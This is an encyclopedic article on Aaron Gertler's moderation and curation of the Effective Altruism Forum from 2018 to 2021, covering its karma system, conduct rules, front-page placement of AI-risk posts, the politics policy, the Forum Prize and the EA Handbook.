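# Aaron Gertler's moderation of the EA Forum and its discussion of AI risk

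## What did Aaron Gertler do at the EA Forum, and under what rules?

Aaron Gertler is a writer who ran the Effective Altruism Forum, a public discussion site, from late 2018 to December 2021. He worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity behind the site. In those years the Forum was a main public venue for arguing about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, even human extinction. Its users also argued about whether AI risk deserves more money and effort than poverty or animal suffering. Gertler edited their drafts, wrote newsletters, recruited authors and moderated comments.

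### Effective altruism and AI risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. They disagree about what those ways are, and they call comparing the options "cause prioritization". For example, a donor with $10,000 might weigh malaria nets against a campaign for farm animals, or against part of an AI safety researcher's salary.

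Max Dalton of CEA wrote the essay that introduced the relaunched EA Forum in November 2018. He cited two philosophers, Peter Singer and Nick Bostrom, to show how much ideas had mattered to the movement. Singer's drowning child argument holds that if you would wade into a pond to save a child, you should also give money to save children far away. Dalton credited it with sending tens of millions of dollars to effective charities. He also credited Bostrom's writing on existential risk (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) with creating a thriving field of work.

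AI risk is mainly a concern of Bostrom's side of the movement. Many of the people who rank it first are longtermists, who think that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, so a longtermist can rank even a small chance of it above large harms in the present. Others who rank AI risk first aren't longtermists, but expect dangerous systems soon enough to threaten people now alive. Either way, a Forum post about AI was often also an argument about where the movement's money and careers should go.

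The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had a stake in that argument. Besides the Forum, it ran a grants program and the EA Global conferences, and it had its own opinion on which causes deserved priority. Its staff admitted this in their plan for the new site, published in mid-2018. They promised to moderate by agreed standards of discussion, not by the conclusions people reached, and asked users to hold CEA to those standards.

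### The relaunch and the karma system

The first EA Forum opened in 2014 with material from an older group blog, according to the site's wiki entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*. Volunteers ran it until July 2017, when they handed it to CEA, which announced the change in *Changes to the EA Forum* (2017). A year later, the site's hosting company warned that it would stop hosting the site at the end of 2018. CEA considered using an off-the-shelf product, repairing the old code or building its own software, then chose the software of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI whose community overlaps with EA. The new Forum opened fully on 7 November 2018.

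With the software came LessWrong's version of karma, the points that users' votes give to posts, comments and their authors. On the old site the newest post simply stood at the top. On the new one, position depended on both age and karma, through a lightly modified version of the formula that the technology site Hacker News uses. A reader could cast a normal vote with a click or a strong vote by holding the button down, and both kinds gained weight as the voter's own karma grew. These are some of the steps on the scale that CEA published before the launch:

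| Voter's own karma | Points per normal vote | Points per strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 25,000 | 3 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 3 | 16 |

No user was above the 5,000 step at the time. A strong downvote from someone at that step still took eight points off a post, and eight newcomers would have had to strongly upvote the post to restore them.

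CEA's staff listed accusations of elitism among the plan's risks. They argued that people who had contributed more should have a bigger say in what counts as good, and that the users with the most karma held very different views. One user replied that nobody on the team really understood how karma affects people's motivation, and that if the LessWrong system was doing subtle damage, copying it would repeat the damage. A team member granted the point but said changes would have to wait until the move was over. All of this happened before CEA hired Gertler, who inherited the voting system.

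### Gertler's job

*CEA update, October/November 2018* (2018) introduced him on 1 November 2018 as a Content Writer on a three-month trial. He was to manage the EA Newsletter and write for CEA's websites and the Forum; the update did not mention moderation. He had founded a student EA group at Yale and written his thesis there on how charities could communicate better with donors. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had recently turned him down in the last round of hiring, and its staff had pointed him to the CEA event that led to his application.

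The four moderators at the launch were Max Dalton, Howie Lempel, Denise Melchin and Julia Wise. Gertler started moderating soon afterwards. On 20 December 2018, Gertler (2018) announced in *Forum Update* that Lempel was stepping down and asked for volunteers to replace him, at one to three hours a week. In February 2019 he told a user that he helped to moderate the site. The final version of the EA Forum's user guide, from early 2022, links to a talk he gave and describes him as the Forum's "lead moderator at the time".

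How much of his week did that take? In July 2021, by then with the title of Content Specialist, Gertler published what he called very rough estimates:

- About 25% went on writing and editing for other people, which covered CEA's own emails and progress reports as well as Forum drafts that users sent him.
- Another 25% went on things he sent out himself, among them the newsletter, an email digest of Forum posts and the announcements of the Forum's prize.
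- Email and outside meetings took about 20%. Here he counted technical support, and asking people to write for the Forum or to hold an "ask me anything" session (AMA), in which users question a guest.
- Planning and internal meetings took 15%, and text for websites, including a handbook of EA ideas, the last 15%.

Moderation has no line of its own. Some of it probably sat inside the email line, and the estimate covers one moment in his third year, but it is hard to read it as the timetable of someone who mainly policed a site. Editing and encouragement took more of his hours. (Hours are a poor guide to influence, of course. A ban takes a few minutes to issue.)

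His farewell post, *Announcing my retirement*, published on 25 November 2021, gives a similar picture. He wrote that he had enjoyed giving feedback to a few hundred people, organizing AMAs, running a writing contest, building up the digest and holding workshops for EA groups. The only moderating he mentioned was deleting "a truly staggering number" of comments advertising escort services. His last day was 10 December, and the other moderators would handle the basics until CEA found a replacement.

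The replies were warm. One user called him the best forum moderator they had ever seen. Another wrote that without his encouragement and offers to edit, they would have felt much less comfortable starting to post. A third estimated that the Forum had grown more than fourfold since he joined, without saying by what measure, and a fourth asked how CEA planned to replace its "singular and dedicated face". People seldom bring complaints to a farewell, so the thread is weak evidence of how fair he was in disputes. It is better evidence of what users noticed, since they thanked him for reading drafts, answering them and making the Forum less frightening, and nobody mentioned a particular ruling. By 2026 the post had 379 karma, more than anything else Gertler had posted there.

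Lizka Vaintrob took over the job. *Hello from the new Content Specialist at CEA* lists Vaintrob's duties, which included the newsletter, the digest, "some moderation", workshops, contests and feedback on drafts. Gertler joined Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, as a communications officer in January 2022. He now writes web content for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization.

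### The conduct rules

Gertler worked under rules set out in *How to use the Forum* (Wise and Gertler, 2018). The guide was first posted on 5 September 2018, about two months before the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced his hiring. Wise had posted the original text for comment that same week in CEA's *Additional plans for the new EA Forum* (2018), so the core of the rules is not Gertler's. He did help maintain them, and was still doing so on 14 January 2022, a month after he had left, when he thanked a user for spotting an outdated instruction and said he was removing it. The guide's joint byline doesn't show which of the two wrote any given later line. A new series of posts replaced the guide in April 2022.

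The aims changed little over those years. The guide asked for writing that was accurate, kind and relevant, and for a "scout mindset", which means trying to see what is true instead of making one's own side win. It asked writers to make clear what they believed, why, and what would change their minds, and to make concrete predictions where they could. Instead of writing "we should fund X", for example, they might say what funding X would lead to, and on what condition. Polish did not matter much. A later addition suggested that writers with rough ideas open with an "epistemic status", a line on how certain or serious they are.

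A shorter list covered what moderators discouraged and might delete. In September 2018 the list was unnecessary rudeness or offensiveness, material advocating major harm or illegal activities, abuse, spam, and other behavior that interferes with good discourse. By 2022 moderators had removed "abuse" and added commercial messages unrelated to EA and information hazards "that concern us". An information hazard is true information that could do harm if it spread, such as a recipe for a pathogen. In the later version, moderators also promised to tell authors when they removed something and to discuss whether a revised version might be acceptable. The 2018 instruction to users to watch for their own bias toward particular ideologies, people or causes was gone.

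Neither list favored one cause over another, so people who thought AI risk was absurd had to meet the same standard of argument as people who thought nothing else mattered. The rules on voting were much looser. The guide banned "mass voting" against everything a user had written, but otherwise let people vote by any criteria they chose. Although users had to be civil and explain their reasons in comments, they could downvote a post on AI just because they disliked its conclusion.

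Gertler (2018) gave his own first statement of the norms on launch day, in *What's Changing With the New Forum?* He reported that some users had found the old site intimidating because posts drew a lot of criticism and few positive suggestions, and discussion soon died. He recommended "supportive skepticism". Criticizing an idea was fine, he wrote, but it was better to support its strongest parts, try to patch the holes and hand it back kindly. The goal was to find good ideas, even in a flawed argument, rather than to defeat bad ones. Whittlestone and Hutchinson (2015) had used the phrase on the old site nearly four years earlier, in *Supportive scepticism in practice*, which followed a post in which Jess Whittlestone worried that the community's skepticism was making it less supportive.

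This ideal is hard to apply in a debate about priorities. If the case for or against working on AI risk fails at its first premise, a critic cannot fix it and can only explain why it fails. Gertler's wording allows for this, since he called criticism fine, but he was still asking for more effort from critics than from the people making proposals.

In the same post, he said the moderators wanted to be only a little more active than before. They would mostly give positive feedback and expected to use powers such as deleting comments "very rarely".

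An invented example shows what the norms asked for in practice. Suppose that in 2020 someone posts an essay in favor of malaria charities, and a reader with short AI timelines (that is, one who expects very capable AI soon) comments:

> AGI is ten years away and anyone still buying bed nets is kidding themselves. Do the math.

The comment is rude, and it contains a confident forecast with no reasons behind it. A version that meets the guide, also invented, might run:

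> I'm quite unsure about this. I follow machine learning but have never made a careful forecast. I'd put the chance that AI can do most office jobs by 2032 at about 30%, mainly because language models keep improving as developers train bigger ones. If the next two generations are barely better, I'd drop to 10%. At 30%, I think a donor who gives only to malaria charities should consider moving some money to AI safety. I don't know how much good the extra money would do there, though, and I find your evidence on bed nets the hardest part to answer.

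The writer still has short timelines and wants money to move, but now the essay's author can dispute the 30%, or the step from the forecast to the donation, and both will know in a few years whether the models stalled. Going by what Gertler wrote at the launch, the first version would more likely have received downvotes and a request to rephrase than been deleted.

People with unpopular opinions could also write under another name. Gertler told users that the Forum's staff would rather they published under a pseudonym than not at all. The guide allowed more than one account per person but prohibited impersonating other people, voting twice on the same post or comment, and using several accounts to repeat one opinion. To enforce these limits, moderators could see the IP address behind a post and the identity of every voter, and they promised to use that access only against fake accounts and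 mass downvoting. A moderator also checked each new user's first post or comment before it appeared, to guard against spam.

None of the versions defined rudeness. In January 2022 a newcomer with long experience of other forums complained about this, since manners differ from site to site, and asked what exactly the word meant. Gertler, who noted that he was no longer a moderator and was just thinking out loud, compared the rules of three other sites. He found that those of Hacker News and a Reddit debating board were about as brief as the Forum's, while Quora's were far more thorough and far longer. He thought more precise rules would always have to be longer. The Forum had chosen brevity, but users who wanted more detail could consult a list of past moderator comments, linked from the guide, and infer from those cases what counted as rude.

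## How did moderators decide which AI posts reached the front page?

On the relaunched Forum, a moderator first checked that a new author's post wasn't spam. Every post then stayed on its author's personal blog, a list on the author's own page that most readers wouldn't see, until a moderator moved it to a more visible category. After that, its votes and age determined how high it ranked.

At the launch there were two such categories, Frontpage and Community. On 7 November 2018, Gertler described Frontpage as the place for lasting material on the ideas of effective altruism, and Community as the place for organizations' news and issues within the movement. If a post fitted both, moderators put it in Community, so that people could discuss ideas on Frontpage without keeping up with the movement's affairs. Under these rules, a technical paper on training AI systems safely would go on Frontpage,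 and an AI safety group's annual report in Community. An essay arguing that the movement spends too much on AI risk would also go in Community, because it is about both AI and the movement.

Authors could also influence where their posts started, since every post began with a normal upvote from its author, who could change it to a strong one. When a user asked whether this was a bug, a team member said it was meant to let authors draw attention to unusually valuable posts, and that the team would watch for people who strong-upvoted everything they wrote.

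### Technical posts on AI safety

Gertler's first definition of Frontpage was narrower than the one that survives. He wrote that these posts should be useful or interesting even to people who knew only the basic concepts of EA. The next morning, a user named Richard objected that intellectual progress often depends on fairly advanced ideas. He asked whether a post on AI safety for people who already know the basics of machine learning would qualify, and if not, where it would go.

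A moderator replied 18 minutes later that "basic concepts" was the wrong phrase and that such a post belonged on Frontpage. By that evening, Gertler had rewritten the definition to say that Frontpage posts would usually interest a wide range of readers but could also discuss more advanced ideas.

The edit probably mattered more for AI than for most causes. A beginner can follow an argument about malaria nets, but much AI safety research requires some knowledge of machine learning. Under the first wording, a strict moderator could have kept that research off Frontpage, and newcomers would have learned about AI risk there mainly through popular introductions. Gertler wrote the new definition, but a user had spotted the problem and another moderator had decided how to resolve it.

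### The plan to leave some posts on Personal Blog

For the first six weeks, moderators moved every post to Frontpage or Community. One moderator told Richard that the moderators wanted to intervene slightly less than LessWrong's did, but might revisit this. On 20 December 2018, Gertler announced that the moderators tentatively planned to leave some posts on personal blogs. These posts would still appear in the list of all posts, and the author's followers would still get a notification.

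He gave two reasons. Some users had said they would feel more comfortable posting if their weaker or narrower pieces stayed on their own blogs. Other posts met the guidelines, but the moderators did not want to promote them. His example was a post, since deleted by its author, that asked hypothetically whether EA-style reasoning might justify violence. The moderators were glad its author had heard the counterarguments but did not want to endorse the post by moving it to Frontpage.

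Posts were more likely to move up if they had many upvotes and few downvotes, if they pursued interesting and important questions of broad relevance, and if they were clear and well argued, even when brief or unfinished. The criterion about votes is partly circular, because a post that few people see collects few upvotes. The criterion about important questions is a bigger problem, because the Forum's users disagreed about what was important. A moderator who thinks AI risk is the problem of the century and one who thinks it is science fiction could both apply Gertler's wording honestly and still choose differently between a post on whether an advanced AI would resist being switched off and an equally careful post on deworming pills.

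Gertler wrote that the main worry was that the plan would complicate the moderators' job and introduce more judgement calls, when they wanted the Forum to stay "cause-neutral", meaning not to favor one cause over another. He offered to discuss it in the comments, but the users who replied asked about co-authorship and endnotes, and one praised the new table of contents. There is no way to tell how neutral the moderators were in practice without a count, by cause, of the posts they left on personal blogs.

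### The delayed review of AI research

*2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (Larks, 2018) came out two days before that announcement, during what charities call giving season, the last weeks of the year, when many donors choose where to give. It surveyed the year's research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and compared the organizations doing that research as places to donate.

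Its author later complained in a comment that getting the review promoted to Frontpage had taken several emails and four days, about a third of the remaining giving season. That is about right, since the review was posted with fourteen days of December left. The reviewer proposed letting users with more than about 1,000 karma post straight to the front page, with moderators moving any misplaced posts afterwards. Karma already kept spam down, the reviewer argued, so there was little need to make established users wait. The reviewer acknowledged that the complaint might be hypocritical, having helped to moderate a Facebook group and sometimes been slow to approve posts there.

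A shortage of moderators seems a likelier explanation for the delay than hostility to the topic, since Lempel was stepping down that same week. Hostility is unlikely because a moderator had already said that specialist posts on AI safety belonged on Frontpage, and the 2017 edition of the review had been the most upvoted post in the Forum's history, according to the EA Newsletter (2018). It isn't known which moderator handled the review, so the delay can't be attributed to Gertler personally.

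The review still reached 118 points, the highest score of any Forum post from December 2018. But a guide for donors is much less useful after 31 December, and later upvotes could not make up for the four lost days. A moderator with no opinion about AI could have reduced donations to an AI charity just by being busy.

### Community becomes a tag

Gertler had introduced tags, which are topic labels on posts, on 1 June 2020. Users could attach existing tags, but only moderators could create new ones, because he didn't want separate tags for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "AI risk". Later that year the team turned Community from a category into a tag, most likely in the update that JP Addison, who worked on the site, posted on the Forum on 28 August 2020. The complaint about the delayed AI review was one of two comments on Addison's post. In the other, a user found it strange that a post had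 to wait for a moderator before appearing on the front page. Neither comment seems to have received a reply there.

From then on, moderators chose only between Frontpage and Personal Blog, and readers could filter Community posts like posts with any other tag. However, every account hid Community posts from the home page by default.

That default made research on AI easier to find than arguments about how much the movement should care about AI. A post on how an AI system might deceive its trainers would show up on the home page, but a post on whether EA organizations were too devoted to AI risk would probably carry the Community tag, and most newcomers would miss it. Posts praising that devotion would be treated the same way, so the rule did not favor either side.

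By early 2023, more than a year after Gertler left, Community posts were again mixed in with the others. In February his successor, Lizka Vaintrob, announced a test that moved them to a separate section lower on the home page. After about a month, the staff decided to keep the section and collapsed it by default, so that readers had to click to see the posts. Most of the feedback was strongly positive. Some users feared that the section would hide conversations the movement needed, for example about the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor. The staff saw no significant drop in engagement with Community posts relative to others, though a before-and-after comparison can't establish causation.

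They also considered exempting organizations' updates from the section, but decided against it because posts criticizing those organizations would have stayed inside. With that exemption, an AI safety group could have announced its plans on the main list while its critics' responses appeared in the collapsed section below.

In April 2023, user Henry Howard asked on the EA Forum why almost every post on the front page was about AI safety. The new Community section may have contributed, since taking Community posts off the main list raises the share of every other subject. ChatGPT had also been released five months earlier, and people everywhere were writing far more about AI.

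### Election posts

The clearest placement rule from Gertler's time concerned politics. On 7 August 2020, three months before a US presidential election, he wrote on the EA Forum that moderators would not ban anything for being political. They would, however, limit the space given to partisan discussion, because in their experience it polarized public forums and used up a community's attention.

Posts for or against a candidate would stay on Personal Blog. So would neutral requests for opinions about a candidate, since the answers would mostly be advocacy. Posts on policies with only a tenuous connection to the main EA causes would stay there too. Policies directly connected to core causes could go on Frontpage, as could general systems for evaluating any candidate. For posts about AI, the policy works out roughly like this (the titles are invented):

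| Post | Likely placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The case for the AI testing bill" | Frontpage | Policy directly tied to a core cause |
| "Vote for Smith, who has the best AI platform" | Personal Blog | Advocacy for a candidate |
| "What do people think of Smith's record on AI?" | Personal Blog | Invites advocacy |
| "A scoring system for candidates' AI policies" | Frontpage | Works for any candidate |
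| "Smith's AI bill is excellent, so vote for Smith" | Probably Personal Blog | The policy argument ends in an endorsement |

The policy somewhat favored writers on AI. Because AI risk was already a core cause, they could discuss an AI bill without first proving that the subject belonged on the Forum. Someone who thought labor law mattered just as much would have to prove it, possibly on Personal Blog, where posts had fewer readers. A later commenter objected that there was no official list of main causes and no test of what counted as "tenuous", and that the policy could contribute to a cause staying overlooked. The commenter suggested a trial period with political posts on Frontpage.

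Gertler reserved the right to make exceptions, jokingly giving the example of a "Destroy Human Civilization" party leading the polls in a nuclear-armed country. Readers who believed that the next president's AI policy could decide whether humanity survives might have thought ordinary elections already came close to that scenario.

Four years later, on the day of the 2024 US election, Matthew Rendall objected in *Politics and the EA Forum* (Rendall, 2024) to a decision made under the policy. He had posted a short argument that one presidential candidate was strongly preferable on five counts, including AI governance and nuclear war, and had urged American readers to vote accordingly. The post had 23 karma after about an hour, but it began to attract less attention after it was moved to Personal Blog.

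The site now described Personal Blog as a place for topics that were not closely related to EA, interested few readers or were "difficult to discuss rationally", and no longer mentioned the quality criteria of 2018. Rendall thought only the last of these descriptions could apply to the post, and found that troubling because the election would affect most of the causes EAs cared about. Addison replied by linking to the 2020 policy and quoting it, but did not discuss the post.

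Another user, lilly, saw a double standard, because moderators had left angry posts about Nonlinear, an EA organization in a dispute with former employees, on the front page. Neel Nanda agreed that this was inconsistent but thought the site should instead make such disputes less visible too. James Herbert asked for examples of political threads that had harmed the Forum and suggested loosening the policy to see what happened. A user called harfe thought past threads had been civil partly because of the policy.

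Herbert's question is fair but hard to answer, because the rule keeps partisan posts rare, which leaves little evidence of their effects. Another user, Jason, made a case for the policy that depends less on that evidence. US law limits partisan activity by charities, including the one that hosted the Forum, so moderators would take a legal risk if they chose which endorsements to feature. The movement would also have to work with whoever won. Ulrik Horn suggested that AI was perhaps still a non-partisan issue and might be worth keeping that way. This seems the best reason for an AI safety advocate to accept the policy, since a bill that only one party supports can fail if that party loses the next election.

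Nanda considered moving posts to Personal Blog a mild filter, because regular users could choose to see them, but said it would be closer to censorship if basically everyone left them hidden. The Forum's staff had written in 2023, about a similar setting, that very few people used such options, so Rendall's post probably did disappear from most visitors' home pages.

The EA Forum's *Forum updates and new features* lists changes past June 2025, and none of them replaces the politics policy. The policy therefore probably still stands in 2026, though the latest clear case of a moderator using it is Addison's reply to Rendall.

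### The post about Yudkowsky

Some of the trouble Gertler had predicted came after he left. In 2023 a user posted a long attack on the reliability of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the first people to write at length about AI risk. The moderators moved it to Personal Blog and said its connection to EA and doing good better was "not that clear". Several users objected. Evidence about whether Yudkowsky can be trusted would help readers decide how seriously to take AI risk, since he is one of the best-known people warning about it. One critic of the decision also argued that moderators should be very cautious about taking formal action against substantive criticism of influential people, even harsh criticism.

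The moderator who wrote the note later called it "unambiguously bad" and moved the post back. A colleague had suggested in the moderators' chat that the post was only loosely connected to doing good, and the moderator had not questioned this because they were in a hurry to publish a comment. The moderator thought the bigger error was leaving the line between Frontpage and Personal Blog so messy. An attempt to clarify it the year before had dealt mostly with productivity tips, and the team had never settled the matter.

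The colleague who had pushed hardest for the move also explained it, conceding that it was probably a mistake, though not a blunder. The post had contained insults, since edited out, and its author had agreed with the decision. But the colleague had been wrong to think the post was irrelevant to EA, and admitted to perhaps overreacting after more than ten years of watching people enjoy hating Yudkowsky. In hindsight, asking the author to tone down the insults might have been better.

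Both moderators believed that the move had barely affected the post's visibility. The post also carried the Community tag, so it stayed in the Community section, and as far as they could tell the only change was a small icon beside the title. Some critics were still waiting for an answer a week later, and one wrote that this had made them less interested in the Forum.

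## Which writing on AI risk and other causes did he promote?

Besides helping to sort posts, Gertler drew readers to particular ones by running a prize, an email digest, a newsletter and question sessions with guests, and by working on a handbook for newcomers. Only the prize has a complete public list of selections, and its judges chose posts on AI, on poverty and health, and on animals about equally often.

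### How the Forum Prize worked

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced the EA Forum Prize in September 2018, before it had hired Gertler. It committed to awarding $1,000, $500 and $200 to the best posts each month for at least three months. The voters would be the four moderators and the three users with the most karma: Peter Hurford, Joey Savoie and Rob Wiblin. One user worried that money would crowd out people's other reasons for writing, or tempt them to hold back a good post until a month with weaker competition. CEA had considered this, but decided that getting a lot of good writing at the launch was worth the risk.

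The first winners got $999, $500 and $250. Gertler (2018) explained in *EA Forum Prize* that a prize of exactly $1,000 made the accounting harder. By the July 2019 round CEA was also giving $50 prizes for comments, and from June 2020 five posts won each month instead of three. The prize program cost roughly $20,000 a year.

Gertler wrote the announcements but was not one of the original seven voters. He had joined the judges by the round for January 2019, and by the last round he alone picked the winning comments, though he had only his share of the votes on posts. In the later rounds each judge had ten votes a month, with a limit of three per post, and unused votes carried over. Judges could not vote for their own posts or their colleagues', but otherwise used whatever criteria they liked, so a judge who thought AI risk mattered most could vote on that basis.

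Gertler's explanations of why posts won prizes dealt mostly with how they were written. Larks's 2018 review of AI alignment research, which had waited four days for the front page, won a prize for December. Gertler liked that Larks advised readers on how to read it, hid the conclusions so that readers could form their own first, and disclosed connections with AI organizations. Another winner, from May 2019, argued that making recommender systems (such as the one that picks YouTube videos) serve people's interests should be a cause in its own right. Gertler was not sure it would become a major focus of the movement, but he praised the post for making a full case.

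He did the same in the last round, which covered May to July 2021. First place went to Holden Karnofsky's essay "All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild", the first in a series in which AI plays a large part. Gertler (2021), in *EA Forum Prize*, praised its title, detailed summary and charts, and recommended the rest of the series. His comments don't make clear whether he agreed with Karnofsky.

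He wrote more personally about Nuño Sempere's post on what became of people funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI and other long-term risks. Gertler wrote that his greatest fear for the movement was that its influence and resources would outgrow its efforts to evaluate its own work. He said he would consider funding similar evaluations himself.

### The subjects of the winning posts

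Over 31 rounds, 117 entries won a post prize, all of them on the list at the EA Forum's *Forum Prize* page or in the announcements. Sorting them by main subject, mostly from their titles, gives this rough count:

| Main subject | Winners | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 8 | 7% |
| Partly AI | 5 | 4% |
| Other existential risks and the long-term future | 11 | 9% |
| Global poverty and human health | 13 | 11% |
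| Animals | 14 | 12% |
| The EA movement, careers, giving and running organizations | 47 | 40% |
| Everything else, such as climate, research methods and ethics | 19 | 16% |

The five posts in the "partly AI" row are Karnofsky's essay, a post on information security careers, one on whether economic history points toward a singularity, one on autonomous weapons, and a question session with Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at Open Philanthropy. Someone else might sort a dozen posts differently. But even if all five count as AI posts, AI only ties with poverty and health.

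The biggest group by far was about the movement itself: surveys of its members, career advice, reports on hiring, and outreach to high schools. The Prize drew attention to these posts, but many were probably Community posts, which the home page hid by default from August 2020.

Whether AI's 11% share of the prizes was high depends on its share of eligible posts, but no breakdown of all Forum posts by cause seems to be available for those years, or for 2025 and 2026. The closest comparison is a rough estimate that a user made in an argument over CEA's 2018 handbook. It put about two thirds of the staff at EA organizations at ones focused on the far future, and perhaps 45% of all staff on AI. AI, other existential risks and the long-term future together won only 21% of the prizes. Staff are a poor stand-in for posts, though, and many AI safety researchers published on LessWrong or its sister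 site, the Alignment Forum. The comparison gives no sign that the judges favored AI, but it can't rule it out.

The question of balance came up at the time. Gertler (2020), in *How should we run the EA Forum Prize?*, listed ideas he had heard or thought of, among them having at least one judge for each major cause. Another was to use judges from somewhat outside the community, so that the Prize would reflect fewer of the biases of the movement and its central organizations. User Will Bradshaw opposed both. He could easily remember winners on global health, animal welfare, the long-term future and the movement, and thought that a judge per cause might encourage factions. Hurford checked who had won the most money so far and found a tie between Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, and Ben Kuhn, who had won for posts on global poverty and on starting companies in emerging markets. (Shlegeris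 then broke the tie, taking first place for May 2020 with a post on when to defer to other people's opinions, as Gertler (2020) announced in *EA Forum Prize*.)

Three of the AI-related winners in 2021, Cotra, Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, worked for Open Philanthropy, one of CEA's main funders. Carlsmith had written a draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI. Under CEA's conflict-of-interest policy, the three received no prize money. They still got the publicity, which was probably worth more to them than the money because they were already paid to think about AI.

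In September 2021, CEA compared how often authors posted in the six months before and after winning the Prize, with a control group. Winning made no visible difference. Several users thought this was the wrong test, since a prize should motivate people before they win it. But few of the dozens of users Gertler had interviewed said that the Prize made them write more. Richard Ngo, who won a prize for a post on technical AI safety research, was one exception. He had said in 2020 that he found it "disproportionately motivating", more than he would endorse on reflection.

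The Prize's effect on reading was easier to see. When Gertler announced in October 2021 that the Prize was ending, one user said that it had barely improved their writing but had definitely led them to read more good posts. Another had just read one and a half of the winning posts because of the announcement. By then CEA was trying contests instead, the first of which offered $22,000 in prizes for fiction.

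### The digest, the newsletter and other channels

Gertler invited users to sign up for a weekly email digest of Forum posts in September 2020. A year later, according to a member of the Forum's team, people were opening it about 700 times a week, more than the total views of an average Prize announcement. The digest was also much less selective than the Prize. It was probably his strongest regular way to draw attention to a post, but it is harder to study because in 2021 the public archive went back only about 20 issues. Nobody seems to have counted how many of its posts were about each cause.

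The monthly EA Newsletter's section of news from organizations grew into a separate series of Forum posts. Gertler (2021) began the January edition of *EA Organization Updates* with 80,000 Hours, whose news included a podcast interview with Cotra. In a list like this, a cause with many active organizations gets more space even if the editor has no preference.

The job still includes both emails. Tremlett (2025) wrote in *Writing about my job* that the content strategist is responsible for addressing Forum content that is bad, skewed or not useful. But to notice a skew, someone has to decide what the right mix of content would be.

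In February 2021, Gertler published a guide to "ask me anything" sessions. In May he posted a session on psychedelics, a topic outside the movement's usual causes, with the writers Tim Ferriss and Michael Pollan and the researcher Matthew Johnson. It reached 149 karma. Cotra's session that January drew 105 comments, though it isn't clear whether Gertler had invited her.

He first offered feedback on drafts to everyone in July 2019, in a post that reached 118 karma, and later suspended the offer. The subjects he worked on depended on which authors asked for feedback. The drafts were private, so there is no way to tell how many were about AI.

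### The third edition of the EA Handbook

CEA's handbook is a collection of introductory readings where newcomers often meet the movement's ideas. The second edition, published in 2018, drew complaints that it gave too much space to AI and the long-term future and too little to poverty and animals. The user who counted staff at EA organizations was trying to work out how to divide the space fairly, but doubted that staff numbers should decide it. A defender of the edition wrote that it reflected the best current understanding of which causes to prioritize.

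Both sides had a point. The title *The Effective Altruism Handbook* suggests a fair sample of the movement's views. But an editor who thinks AI might kill everyone will find it strange to give AI the same number of pages as every other topic.

Gertler began work on a third edition in 2019 and asked the Forum's users on 30 September what it should contain. He planned to use excerpts from a much wider range of articles, rather than a few full articles, and to publish them first as Forum posts so that users could help improve them. By 28 May 2020 he had finished one section, on the movement's main ideas and how they motivate people to act, and asked for feedback before going further. In April 2021 he advertised for paid volunteers to test introductory material.

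The completed edition opened with general sections on effectiveness, how much charities differ in impact, and extending compassion to more beings. Later sections covered longtermism. Gertler thought the early sections balanced the later ones because they drew on present-day causes. A critic disagreed, arguing that the early sections taught general principles while the later ones argued for a particular set of priorities. The critic granted that the edition was more balanced if the optional readings counted as much as the essential ones, but thought the layout made it plain that readers should treat them differently.

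The same user was also bothered that the section of criticisms left out what they considered the most common objection to longtermism, that the far future is extremely hard to influence. This is a serious gap for a newcomer weighing AI risk. Someone can accept that future people matter enormously and still doubt that a donation today would change anything for those people.

Some people also complained about the process, because each test reader had seen only part of the material and couldn't judge the balance of the whole. Gertler replied that he had also written to four people and that two had sent useful comments. He wished he had written to more, and gave the "dumb-but-true" excuse that he had been busy with many projects. He added that anyone who wanted to draft a version focused on near-term causes would have a very good chance of getting a grant.

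Someone else involved, however, thought CEA had consulted several people who weren't longtermists, including critics of the second edition, and said that Gertler had not led the project. He clearly started the third edition and gathered material for it, but other people may have been mostly responsible for its final balance.

When CEA revised the handbook again, its staff wrote that people would disagree about both how to split it between causes and how to decide on that split. In August 2023, MvK, McCurdy and McGurk (2023) asked for suggestions again in *Request for public input*. Hundreds of people a year were reading the handbook in CEA's online courses alone. Its balance of causes probably shaped more first impressions of AI risk than the Prize did, since a course assigns a set list of readings, while a Prize announcement only suggests a few posts.

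### CEA's account of its choices

CEA put its approach to moderation and curation on its website in October 2022, ten months after Gertler left. Max Dalton, who ran CEA from January 2019 to February 2023, said the page broadly described what it had tried to do throughout that time. In *CEA's Approach to Moderation and Content Curation*, Dalton (2023) drew attention to the page after hearing that people wanted CEA to explain itself, and took the blame for not publicizing it sooner.

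He did not think any version would please everyone. He wrote that a site with "effective altruism" in its name ought to represent the views of effective altruism, but that there is no single view to represent because the people in it disagree. Asking for advice helps only partly, because an editor tends to ask people in their own network, who probably share the editor's biases. If the editor includes every viewpoint, the result may be incoherent.

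Dalton also said that CEA's staff were often drawn to longtermism and existential risk, so readers should expect a slight bias in that direction, even though the staff sought out people who disagreed. He had done so for the handbook in particular, but wasn't sure he had handled the problem well.

The complaints about the handbook fit Dalton's description, but the Prize results don't show such a lean. One possible reason is that the Prize panel included prominent users from outside CEA's staff and could only choose from that month's posts. Someone compiling an introduction can choose from everything ever written, and has to decide how much space to give each cause.

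### Gertler's own posts about AI

Gertler published more than 200 posts while he ran the Forum, many of them routine announcements. About seven have titles that clearly concern AI, and in most of those he shared other people's work, including an Open Philanthropy report on how much computing power would match the human brain and a summary of its grants for AI governance.

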